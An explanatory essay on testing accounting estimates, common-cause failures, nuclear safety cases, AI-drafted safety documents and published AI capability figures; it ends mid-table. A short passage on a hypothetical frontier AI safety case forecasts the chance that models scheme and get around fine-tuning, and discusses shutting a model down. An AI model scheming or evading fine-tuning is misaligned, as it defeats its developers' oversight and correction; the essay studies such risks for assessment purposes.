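Suppose the warranty program counts only repairs from the first six months after each sale, although the guarantee lasts a year. If half of last year's 300 repairs came within those six months, it will calculate a failure rate of 1.5% and a provision of £7,200, both half what they should be. The saved program will return the same wrong figures on every run. Two EigenAI operators would get identical hashes, and a zero-knowledge proof of the calculation would be valid.

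Secrecy can make such an error harder to find. A checker who reads the code may notice the six-month limit, but a bank that receives only a proof or a signed hash can't. The company should therefore publish the program and hide only the data. Publication helps less when an AI model makes the decisions, because nobody can tell from its weights how it decides whether the guarantee covers a repair. The checker has to test the model on repair notes with known answers.

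## Testing the estimates and assumptions

If the failure rate in the warranty record is 5% instead of 3%, the company should expect 600 claims on its 12,000 machines and needs a provision of £24,000, not £14,400. The arithmetic is correct at either rate, but the published provision is £9,600 too low if 5% is right, so someone has to justify using 3%.

The main standards for auditing accounting estimates are the international standard, IFAC's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, and its American counterpart, PCAOB's *AS 2501*. The Australian edition of the international standard, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 540* (2022), defines an accounting estimate as an amount of money subject to estimation uncertainty, or "susceptibility to an inherent lack of precision in measurement". The auditor has to decide whether the estimate is reasonable, meaning that the company properly applied the accounting rules for choosing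 its method, data, assumptions and final figure, and for disclosing the uncertainty.

A reasonable estimate can still turn out wrong. A company might set aside £14,400 based on good evidence, then receive 600 claims because of a fault nobody could have known about. Another company might guess £14,400 and happen to be right, but that would not make its estimate reasonable.

Both standards offer three approaches, which auditors can combine: testing how the company made the estimate, making an independent estimate, or looking at what happened afterwards. Arithmetic is a small part of the first. IAASB's *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches* includes checks on whether the calculations are accurate, the data are reliable, the assumptions are consistent with each other, and the company's choices suggest bias.

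### Listing the assumptions

The warranty record labels three assumptions: new machines fail as often as last year's, repair prices stay the same, and interest is negligible. Those are only the ones that the AI system or the financial controller noticed. To find others, the checker can ask what would have to be true for each step to give the right answer.

The failure rate comes from machines sold in the year to June 2025, because that is the latest full year of sales for which every guarantee has ended. This choice is sensible but leaves out every machine sold since, so a fault that first appeared in autumn 2025 can't affect the 3%. The £40 cost assumes that the company will keep repairing machines. If it replaced them at £150 each, 360 claims would cost £54,000.

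The PCAOB tells auditors to compare assumptions about a company's intentions with its past behaviour, written plans and stated reasons, and to ask whether the company can do what it intends. Here the checker could find out whether the repair firm's contract lasts until June 2027.

Some assumptions need less work than this. Under AS 2501, an assumption is ordinarily significant if a small change in it would change the estimate a lot, or if it is open to manipulation or bias, involves unobservable data, or depends on what the company intends to do. The failure rate is clearly significant, and the interest assumption probably isn't.

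### Varying the assumptions

The checker then changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the provision.

| Assumption | In the record | Alternative | Provision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 3.0% | 5.0% | £24,000 | +£9,600 |
| Failure rate | 3.0% | 2.5% | £12,000 | −£2,400 |
| Repair cost | £40 | £44 | £15,840 | +£1,440 |
| Repair cost | £40 | £38 | £13,680 | −£720 |
| Interest | None | 5% a year, with payment after six months on average | About £14,050 | About −£350 |

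The alternative values need to be about equally plausible. A 10% rise in either the failure rate or the repair cost adds £1,440, so the common shortcut of raising every assumption by 10% doesn't show which one matters more. The failure rate does, because the evidence leaves it more uncertain.

The PCAOB also requires auditors to consider assumptions in combination. At a failure rate of 5% and a repair cost of £44, the provision is £26,400, which is £960 more than the original provision plus the two separate increases. The failure rate and repair cost could easily rise together, since a worse pump might fail more often and cost more to replace.

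Working backwards from the decision often helps. If an error of £5,000 would change a lender's decision, the provision would have to reach £19,400 for the error to be that large, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 4%. The checker then only has to find out whether the rate could plausibly be above 4%, which is easier than finding the rate itself.

### Evidence for 3% or 5%

Last year's repair rate of 3% comes from 300 repairs on 10,000 machines. With that many machines, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, at about 2.7% to 3.3%. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in last year's data, so it can't show whether this year's machines have the same repair rate.

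The evidence for 5% comes from the newest batch. If the batch has 400 machines and 20 have needed repairs, the 95% interval is much wider, at about 3.3% to 7.6%. At a true rate of 3%, a batch of this size would have 20 or more repairs only about 2% of the time. That looks like good evidence of a problem, unless somebody picked the batch as the worst of ten, because the chance of at least one such batch among ten is about 18% even if nothing has changed. But if customers have had these machines for only six months, the full-year rate will probably be higher than 5%.

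The repair log may not settle the matter, so the checker should look for a physical reason, such as a pump from a different supplier in the newest batch. If 4,000 of the 12,000 machines have that pump and fail at 5%, while the rest fail at 3%, neither original rate is right for the whole group, and the company should expect 440 claims and set aside £17,600.

Other departments' plans are useful too, because AS 2501 requires significant assumptions to be consistent with those the company uses elsewhere. If the purchasing department has ordered parts for 600 repairs, it presumably expects more than the 360 assumed in the estimate.

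The best evidence is the claims that arrive after the date of the account. If they arrive evenly, a 3% rate means about 30 a month and a 5% rate about 50, or roughly 90 and 150 by the end of September. Chance typically moves these totals by only about 10, so the two rates are fairly easy to tell apart. If faults usually take longer to appear, the checker can compare the September total with last year's claims at the same age. The PCAOB warns that conditions may change between the date of the account and the later event, and a lender who needs the figures in July can't wait for the September total.

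### Making an independent estimate

A checker who starts from the company's 3% may find it hard to move far from that figure. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a staff publication on estimates, warns that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. ISA 540 requires auditors to design tests that aren't biased towards such evidence.

The simplest precaution is for the checker to estimate the failure rate before seeing the company's figure. An AI checker needs a new session that contains the evidence but not that figure. Its instructions also need neutral wording, such as "What failure rates could this log support?", because "Find support for a failure rate of 3%" invites agreement.

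A second calculation is an independent check only if it uses different evidence from the first. The repair firm charged £12,000 for last year's 300 repairs, or £1.20 for each of the 10,000 machines sold. Multiplying £1.20 by this year's 12,000 machines gives £14,400, which matches the original estimate exactly. But this calculation uses the same repairs and invoices as the original, so it would be wrong for the same reasons. A better comparison would use the manufacturers' test results for the pump and other parts. If these suggest a failure rate of 4.5%, the provision would be £21,600.

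The checker may prefer a range to a single figure. Under AS 2501, an auditor's range must contain only reasonable outcomes and have enough evidence to support it. A range of 0% to 10% would allow any provision up to £48,000, so almost no company could fail the test. If the evidence supports 3.0% to 4.5%, the range is £14,400 to £21,600, and the company's figure is at the bottom of that range.

A range like this would also let the bank check whether it would still lend if the provision were £21,600 instead of £14,400. The range should come with the assumption that produces it and some indication of how likely the high end is.

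Auditors find this difficult in practice. The IAASB is reviewing how well the revised standard works, and its *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) notes that an auditor's range is sometimes several times wider than the materiality threshold for the accounts as a whole. The UK regulator's response, the FRC's *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey* (2026), says the standard has largely achieved its purpose but passes on auditors' requests for guidance on when to use a range, how to handle very uncertain estimates and how to use technological tools.

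The FRC also describes the risk that, if an auditor's own estimate reveals an error, management may simply adopt the auditor's figure. An AI producer could do this even more easily, because it could write plausible steps leading to £21,600 within seconds. The company and the checker would then agree only because the company had copied the checker's figure, so the checker should ask for new evidence as well as a new figure.

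### Past estimates and choices that lean the same way

The checker can compare old estimates with what happened. If the company set aside too little in each of the past five years, bad luck is a poor explanation. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, the probability of five underestimates in a row would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

The IAASB asks respondents whether changing economic conditions make this comparison difficult. A change of AI model causes a similar difficulty, since last year's estimates may have come from a different system. The checker can give the current model the records as they stood in June 2024, ask for a failure rate and compare that rate with the claims that followed. The test is fair only if the later claims are in neither the files nor the model's training data.

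Bias can also be spread over several estimates. The PCAOB requires auditors to look for it in each estimate and in all of them together. Suppose the checker works out a range for four of the coffee-machine company's estimates:

| Estimate | Reported | Checker's range | Middle of range | Reported figure below middle by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty repairs | £14,400 | £14,400–£21,600 | £18,000 | £3,600 |
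| Debts that customers won't pay | £30,000 | £29,000–£39,000 | £34,000 | £4,000 |
| Refunds for returned machines | £20,000 | £20,000–£28,000 | £24,000 | £4,000 |
| Losses on old stock | £10,000 | £9,500–£15,500 | £12,500 | £2,500 |

All four reported figures are within their ranges, and none is £5,000 or more below the middle, so a checker who tested them one at a time would pass them all. Together, however, they are £14,100 below the middle, which makes profit look higher by the same amount.

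The direction can also change from year to year. If the company chose the top of every range last year and the bottom this year, its profit would appear to grow even if the business hadn't changed. AS 2501 therefore includes the cumulative effect of changes in estimates.

The FRC often finds weak scepticism when it inspects audits. It attributes this mainly to the culture of audit firms, not to the wording of the standard.

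### Estimates made with AI

Companies say they already use AI for these judgements. BDO's *Beyond adoption* (2026) summarises the accounting firm's third annual Audit Innovation Survey of 200 finance leaders. In the survey, 99% said their organisation used AI to generate or inform at least one estimate or judgement that its external auditor reviews. "Inform" could include asking a chatbot to summarise a market report, so the survey doesn't show that AI systems choose the figures.

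While 95% of respondents said they were very or somewhat prepared to explain AI-generated estimates to their auditor, only 49% said they had the documentation and processes to substantiate all AI-assisted outputs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% felt prepared without having the documentation and processes to substantiate every output. 86% worried that overreliance on AI could reduce human judgement.

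Journal of Accountancy's *AI and the audit* reports that 97% of finance leaders in BDO's 2025 survey said they would pay more for audit firms that use advanced technology. BDO sells audits, so it benefits from this result and from companies believing they need help with AI. The answers are self-reported and don't measure the quality of the estimates.

A checker can test an estimate by repeating and rewording the request. For the warranty provision, the checker might give the model the same repair log 20 times with neutral wording. If the suggested rates run from 2.8% to 5.2%, the 3% in the account was one of many answers the model could have given, and somebody may have kept it because they liked it. Next, the checker adds a sentence saying that last year's rate was 3% and runs the request 20 more times. If the typical answer falls from 3.9% to 3.1%, the added sentence has lowered the provision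 by £3,840, although the log is the same. The checker could also test whether the answer changes when the request mentions that the finance director hopes for a low figure.

The spread of the answers measures how consistent the model is, not how uncertain the failure rate is. If the log ends before the new pump arrived, all 20 answers will lack data on that pump.

The AUASB defines management bias as a lack of neutrality by management in preparing information. It is debatable whether this covers bias that comes from the model, but it probably does, because management writes the request and adopts the answer.

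### Two pumps with a shared cause

The most important assumption in a safety account may be in the method rather than in a number. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. The account multiplies 0.001 by 0.001 to conclude that both will fail together once in a million demands. The multiplication is right, but the method assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

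Engineers often set out such calculations as a fault tree, with the unwanted event, here a loss of cooling, at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause the event above it, and their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. An OR gate joins failures that can each cause the event alone, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. In this tree, an AND gate joins the two pump failures.

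Two pumps may fail together because a technician fitted the same wrong seal to both, or because a flood reached both motors. In their university slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that such common-cause failures can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing spare equipment in case some of it fails. They date the first guideline on modelling these failures to the *Reactor Safety Study*, a US nuclear report from 1975.

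The simplest way to include them is the beta-factor model. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If Q is the probability that one pump fails and β is 10%, then:

- Both pumps fail from a shared cause: βQ = 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- One given pump fails for its own reasons: (1 − β)Q = 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009
- Both pumps fail for any reason: 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101

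The joint failure rate is about one in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the rate given in the account. Almost all of the risk comes from the shared cause.

*Common Cause Analysis*, a help page from the software company PTC, describes how to add a shared cause to a fault tree. The analyst replaces each pump failure with an OR gate with two inputs, the pump's own failure and the shared cause, so the same shared cause appears under both pumps. The analyst then finds the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. There are two here: both pumps failing for their own reasons, or the shared cause alone.

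The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Both pumps fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 19,600 |
| 10% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 20% | About 1 in 5,000 |

Adding a third identical pump would reduce the risk from one in a million to one in a billion if failures were independent. With a β of 10%, the risk stays at about one in 10,000. This result probably understates the third pump's benefit. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes that the model assumes a shared cause always disables every component in the group. More detailed models allow a shared cause to disable only some of them.

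The plant's own tests can't easily determine β. If both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands, the operator would need about 30,000 joint tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one joint failure. At one test a week, that would take more than 570 years. Testing each pump separately doesn't help, because each fails once in 1,000 demands whatever β is.

Analysts therefore combine records from many plants. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' failure reports for common-cause events, code them in a database and use them to estimate the models' parameters. A checker can ask which of these data a β of 10% comes from, and whether the pumps in the data resemble the plant's own. The checker can compare the pumps' mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, because the NRC says that components with a high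 potential for shared failures are usually similar in one or more of these.

One NRC report says that a greater potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk from a deficiency at a plant. But another warns that uncertainties in the modelling can lead analysts to overestimate that potential, which could affect decisions. If the estimate (β) is too high, for example, a plant might buy a second brand of pump when the money would do more good elsewhere.

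Financial accounts can contain the same hidden assumption. The warranty program's simulation treats the machines' failures as independent. Under that assumption, the annual repair bill exceeds about £15,600 in only one year in twenty. But all the machines could have the same defective type of pump. If there is a 10% chance that the failure rate is 5% for every machine, the amount that the bill exceeds one year in twenty rises to about £24,000.

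### Disclosed assumptions and false precision

People disagree about whether showing all these steps helps readers. Supporters argue that it lets outsiders substitute their own assumptions. A bank that knows about the faulty pumps can replace 3% with 5% and get £24,000 in seconds, but it can't do this if the company publishes only the £14,400. The FRC says investors have for many years wanted more insight into the judgements behind estimates, and it plans new guidance for auditors' reports in response.

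Detail can make a guess look like a measurement. The decimal place in 3.0% helps a checker recompute the next step, but it may suggest to a reader that the company knows next year's rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. An AI system can also add detail without adding evidence. It could split the 3.0% into guesses of 1.4% for pumps, 0.9% for heaters and 0.7% for seals, and the longer calculation would look more careful than the single number.

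The remedy for false precision seems to be better presentation rather than less disclosure. The company can keep 3.0% in the calculation and report the provision as "£14,400, or up to £21,600 if the failure rate is 4.5%". Most readers still won't substitute their own rate, and if auditors tend to anchor on a company's figure, a busy lender probably does too. Disclosure is most useful to readers who already have some evidence of their own.

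Substitution also works only for assumptions that appear in the calculation. A regulator who reads that 0.001 × 0.001 is one in a million can dispute either pump's failure rate, but can't change β because the calculation leaves it out. Even doubling both rates gives only one joint failure in 250,000 demands, which is still 25 times too low if β is 10%. The account should therefore include a line such as "share of failures with a common cause: 0%", which an engineer would be much more likely to question than the multiplication alone.

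## Checking AI-written safety documents and developers' safety figures

A failure rate can help show that a system is safe, but someone also has to explain why that rate is low enough and what else could go wrong. UK nuclear operators do this in a safety case, which the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment.

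### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the coffee-machine company has to show that its machines won't start fires. Each machine has a heater and a switch that cuts the power if the heater gets too hot. The company argues that a fire can start only if both parts fail.

| Part of the safety case | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most one fire a year per 500,000 machines, which is acceptable in a home | Judge whether that risk is acceptable |
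| Argument | A fire starts only if the heater sticks on and the switch fails | Judge whether there are other causes, and whether one fault could disable both parts |
| Calculation | 0.001 × 0.001 = one fire a year per million machines | Recompute |
| Evidence on heaters | 10 of last year's 10,000 machines had a stuck heater | Trace to the repair log |
| Evidence on switches | The switch failed in 10 of 10,000 bench tests | Trace to the test log, then judge whether the bench resembles a kitchen |

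Checking the calculation takes a second, and checking the evidence takes perhaps a day. But if the safety case omits a possible cause of fire, such as a frayed cable, it fails even though all its figures are correct.

Safety cases for AI models have the same structure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a hypothetical one, in which a developer claims that its model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Part of the argument is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Detecting the attack takes at most one day, revising the safety case at most five, and taking the model offline at most one. The total stays within seven days only if no time passes between these steps. Barrett and colleagues state this condition as a separate claim so that a reviewer can question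 it.

The evidence for the one-day shutdown is a successful test of the emergency procedure, which a checker could trace to a log. Barrett and colleagues raise a doubt, which safety engineers call a "defeater", that the company might not follow the procedure under pressure. Even an accurate log would not resolve this doubt, because it records a test and not what the company would do in a real emergency.

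Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the case that had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part. If the doubts about the parts are independent, the overall confidence is 0.993^7, or about 95.2%. If they aren't, it is still at least 95.1%, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to at most 4.9%.

Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be very hard to reach for a forecast, such as whether executives would really switch off a model that earns money. A full safety case also has far more than seven parts. Several arguments for the same claim might raise overall confidence, provided they don't share a mistake.

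### The Idaho studies

Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre of the US Department of Energy, has tested whether AI can draft part of a preliminary documented safety analysis, which describes a planned nuclear facility, its hazards and its protections. Nuclear safety documents are slow to write and review. Regulators spent over 250,000 staff hours reviewing one US reactor design, and the review involved about two million pages.

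The laboratory first published a plan, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, by Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, in September 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It concerns DOME, a building where companies will test small experimental reactors. People had already written a safety analysis for DOME, and the department had approved it. Under the plan, a Microsoft tool writes its own version from the same kinds of source, and experts who had no part in the original compare the two section by section. The team also regenerates sections to see whether the content stays the same, and asks the tool about things its sources don't cover. Finally, the tool writes the analysis in another format, and department staff review it as if it were a real submission.

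This design is strong because the approved document serves as an answer key, so the experts can find omissions as well as errors. If the experts had helped to write that document, they might mark down anything that differed from their own version.

The case study in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) was much more modest. The tool drafted one chapter, which described the plant in general terms and gave an overview of its safety case. The chapter used a new template that was too different from the approved document for a direct comparison. The reactor was hypothetical, and there was no mock review. The tool was a pre-release version, and it ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because the government's secure cloud didn't yet offer anything newer.

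The team also compared one section of the chapter with versions by two chatbots, and scored each from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The worst error was in the leakage limit for the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The design document sets the limit at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a specified test pressure, but the Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, which isn't in any of the sources. A building that leaked 8,000 would pass under the draft even though it exceeded the real limit. Anyone who traced the limit to the design document would see the error.

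Omissions are again harder to find. ChatGPT scored 5 for factual correctness but left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency.

Even a text with the top score isn't safe to accept without checking. The evaluators quote Claude's description of the protection system as a good example. Under the voting rule it gives, two of four channels must agree before the reactor shuts down, but it lists only three channels. The fourth may be housed elsewhere, or the discrepancy may come from the design documents. A checker should ask about it in either case, and can find it without nuclear expertise by counting the channels.

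Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the Microsoft tool's whole chapter and found several kinds of error:

- Features of other reactors, such as emergency core cooling and control with boric acid, which this design doesn't rely on.
- Typical values in place of the actual ones. The draft gave the reactor's heat output as 600 megawatts, although DOME can host at most 20.
- Missing figures. The tool couldn't read tables or images, and some values didn't exist yet because the reactor was hypothetical.
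- Leftovers from the writing process, including instructions to the model, first-person remarks and parts of conversations between AI agents.
- Repetition, and sections that described what they ought to contain.

The 600-megawatt figure is more dangerous than the leftovers, which are embarrassing but easy to spot. It is a normal value for a larger reactor of the same type, so it looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know this reactor.

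The tool's settings also affected what it left out. The tool splits the source documents into chunks and gives the model those that seem relevant. When neighbouring chunks didn't overlap, the draft covered the reactor building but did not reliably cover some later structures. When the tool accepted only the closest matches, the draft stayed close to its sources but omitted the wind and snow loads. The calculation record for an AI-drafted safety document should therefore include these settings as well as the list of sources.

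Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, propose a format that would make many of these errors easier to find. They write about medical devices, but the idea applies here too. Each safety statement comes with its source, assumptions, checks, review status and history of changes. For the leak limit, the source field would have to point to a page that contains the figure 10,500, and no such page exists. They also propose a way to evaluate the format, but haven't yet shown that it reduces errors.

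Despite the errors, the analysts estimated that the draft could halve the time needed to write the analysis. Nobody timed the work with and without the tool, so Sinha Roy and colleagues go too far when they describe the saving in one place as "demonstrated". If a chapter takes 100 hours to write by hand, the estimate leaves 50 hours for corrections, and tracing every figure to its source could use up much of that.

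The models' scores are already out of date, and newer models would probably make fewer of these errors. The study is more useful for showing what kinds of errors a checker should look for than for estimating how many errors AI drafts contain.

### 208 pages in a day

In March 2026, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced a larger demonstration, in which Everstar's AI tool Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis for the same type of hypothetical reactor into part of a licence application. Gordian produced 208 pages in one day, which would typically take a team of people four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the result was chapter 5 of an application to the NRC, which licenses commercial reactors in the US.

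The day doesn't include all the human work. Experts had written the source documents and the "skill modules", which are instructions that specify what each section needs and require the tool to cite its sources. Somebody then had to review the result. At 15 minutes a page, reviewing 208 pages would take one person 52 hours, more than a working week.

The department says an expert evaluated the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, and that it showed "quality, rigor, and depth". But the reviewer, according to a department spokesperson cited by Nuclear News, judged the document only "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft.

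A review like this can show that a knowledgeable reader found the draft usable, but not how many errors that reader missed. The announcement omits the number of errors, how many figures the expert traced and how long the review took. There was also no approved chapter to compare the draft with. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC among the collaborators, unlike the department's announcement, but neither describes an NRC review of the chapter.

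The tool reportedly sometimes had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range, an error that would be hard to catch by tracing. Suppose a coolant normally runs at 700 to 750 °C and must never exceed 850 °C. If the draft gives 850 °C as the top of the normal range, a checker will find that number in the source, and a program that only matches numbers, like the verifier in Proof-Carrying Numbers, would approve it.

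The department also says the tool "comprehensively" identified missing information. To test this, someone could delete 20 known items from the source documents and count how many the tool reports as missing. If it reported only 14, readers would know that its list of gaps is incomplete. A spokesperson told Nuclear News that gaps in the output came from the preliminary source documents, not from a failure of the tool. That may be right, but without such a test it is hard to tell whether a gap was in the sources or the tool overlooked something.

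The next steps include a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, a rubric for grading confidence in Gordian's performance, and a pilot with approved safety analyses. The pilot should be the most informative, because approved analyses are more complete than preliminary ones.

The announcement also says that a recent Idaho study "highlighted" AI's potential to cut writing and review time by up to 50% while improving accuracy. This wording closely follows the summary of the 2025 plan. The plan describes how to test the tool but contains no results, so it can't support a claim about speed or accuracy.

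### Writing as a way to understand the risk

In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf object to the whole approach. They argue that licensing exists to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and that the documents are a means to this end. An engineer who has to explain why a valve will close may discover that it won't. If an AI system writes the explanation, the engineer loses that chance to find the fault, even though the document may look the same.

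Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that human review will make up for it. People tend to trust the output of automated systems over other information, which psychologists call automation bias, and subtle errors in fluent text are hard to find even for experts. Guerra and Khlaaf expect that careful review would take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a NASA report that found no good evidence that language models can write safety arguments properly. The NASA researchers warned that automation changes what the human does and might "set the human up to fail".

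Some of their evidence on accuracy is out of date. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly. That test measures what a model remembers, whereas the newer tools look things up in documents. They also compare these scores with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, but a quiz score doesn't measure a system's reliability. The 19% slowdown they cite for programmers using AI was measured with tools from early 2025.

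The argument about understanding doesn't depend on any of this, because even a perfect draft wouldn't teach the engineers anything they hadn't read closely. The argument is probably stronger for chapters that require a lot of reasoning about risk, such as an analysis of what happens when a pump fails, than for a description of the site and the road to it. The Idaho chapter was mostly description, so it provides little evidence about chapters that require more analysis.

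The Department of Energy describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Idaho's researchers say that an AI-written draft frees analysts for refinement and oversight. An NRC official quoted by FedScoop says that experts always validate the outputs. None of these statements is a reply to Guerra and Khlaaf, but all of them assume that reviewing a text gives experts enough understanding, which Guerra and Khlaaf dispute.

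The people who ran the tool in the Idaho study weren't nuclear safety specialists. Sinha Roy and colleagues mention this as a point in the tool's favour, but Guerra and Khlaaf would see it as a warning. The study gives some support to Guerra and Khlaaf's view, since it attributes part of the poor result to instructions written without the specialists' help.

An experiment could settle some of this. One group of engineers would write a hazard analysis, and another would correct an AI draft of the same analysis. Both groups would then predict the effects of a design change, such as a smaller backup battery. If the second group did as well and finished sooner, the objection would be much weaker.

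Guerra and Khlaaf both support nuclear power. In the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says nuclear power is safe partly because people spend a lot of time on licensing. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to prohibit generative AI in permitting. The evidence so far doesn't seem to justify a ban on using AI to draft descriptive chapters. For hazard analysis, it seems wise to have people write the analysis first and then use AI to look for gaps.

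### Language models as reviewers

A safety case can be hundreds of pages long, which makes it attractive to have AI review it as well. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review four assurance cases. An assurance case is the general form of a safety case and can also argue for security or reliability. The four included cases for a medical infusion pump and part of Baidu's self-driving software. Each model judged each case on four criteria, such as whether the argument was easy to follow and whether it stood up to criticism. With three styles of instruction and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews.

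The models' average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (correct) to 5 (full of errors), but the models disagreed about individual cases. Two models can disagree and still have the same average, for example if one rates two cases 2 and 4 and the other rates them 4 and 2. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Each value is imprecise because it is based on few reviews, but none suggests that the models shared a standard.

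The infusion pump's safety case has two claims labelled G3. The claim that the design prevents the pump from giving too much of a drug has no evidence under it, while the claim that it prevents the pump from giving too little does. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first claim was unsupported. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both were, apparently because they share a label.

All four models missed some unsupported claims and some duplicate labels, though an ordinary program would find every one. If the safety case is stored as a graph, like the warranty record, the program only has to list the labels that occur twice and the claims with nothing beneath them. Language models are more useful for questions that a program can't answer, such as whether one set of test logs can support claims about both design and operation. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this as doubtful in the Baidu case.

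The models also flagged documents as missing when they existed but the researchers hadn't provided them, which is another reason to give a checker the full record.

Yu and colleagues had no answer key, so they couldn't measure what share of the real flaws each model found. One of the researchers scored the reviews for usefulness, coherence and detail, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. DeepSeek-R1 came out slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, and clear instructions with a worked example generally improved the reviews. All four models are now old. Gangopadhyay and colleagues looked at 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, including 14 on assurance cases, and found similar limits. Studies often used small or public examples, and recurring problems included missed rare hazards and vague or duplicate entries.

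### Confidence figures that repeat

Human experts often disagree about how likely a doubt is to be justified, and an outsider can't re-run their opinions. Barrett and colleagues tried to solve this with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of a small model, GPT-4o-mini:

1. Each copy receives one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and gives a probability.
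2. The program calculates the average and the spread.
3. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points or more, every copy sees a summary and answers again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average in which copies that changed their answers less count for more.

The researchers tested this on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended. The procedure was better calibrated than the website's forecasters, meaning its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. The answer also tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

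They then ran the procedure ten times on each of eight doubts about the cyberattack safety case. It gave a 67% probability that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. It gave a 19% probability that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

So the opinions are fairly reproducible, but they can be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose each copy's answer contains 10 points of random error and 15 points of error that all copies share because they had the same training. Averaging 50 copies cuts the random error to about 1.4 points and leaves the shared error at 15. Giving the copies different job titles adds variety to the answers but no new information. The weighting may even make the result less accurate, because a copy that never changes its answer may be ignoring the others' arguments.

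Good calibration on Metaculus questions is some evidence that the procedure works. But those questions have clear outcomes, whereas nobody will learn for certain whether "67%" was the right figure for a developer's incentives. The procedure may forecast public events well and still judge a company's emergency plan poorly.

Its main advantage is that an outsider can vary the request, as with the warranty estimate. A checker could remove the evidence about the emergency test from the instructions and rerun the procedure. If the answer stays at 67%, the evidence did not affect it. Human experts rarely have the patience to answer the same question 20 times with small changes, and they remember their earlier answers. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining human and AI forecasters, which seems more promising than using either alone, as long as the people answer before they see the model's figure.

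### Figures that outsiders can and can't rework

AI developers and the groups that test their models also publish single figures about what AI can do. These figures inform safety decisions, and outsiders can check some of them much better than others.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with 50% success. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR has the model attempt tasks with known or estimated human times, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

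In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates, and the values for recent models fell by up to 20%. The title of its note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, suggests that the problem was in the modelling. A full 20% reduction would lower 320 minutes to 256. The two Claude models came out nine months apart, so growth from 60 to 320 minutes means a doubling about every 3.7 months, while growth from 60 to 256 means one about every 4.3 months. This comparison uses only two models and assumes that the older figure didn't change, but it shows how a modelling choice can alter a forecast.

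Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported a figure of 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. The index matters for safety because AI systems that do most of the research could improve faster than people can oversee them. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind the index.

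| | METR's time horizons | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
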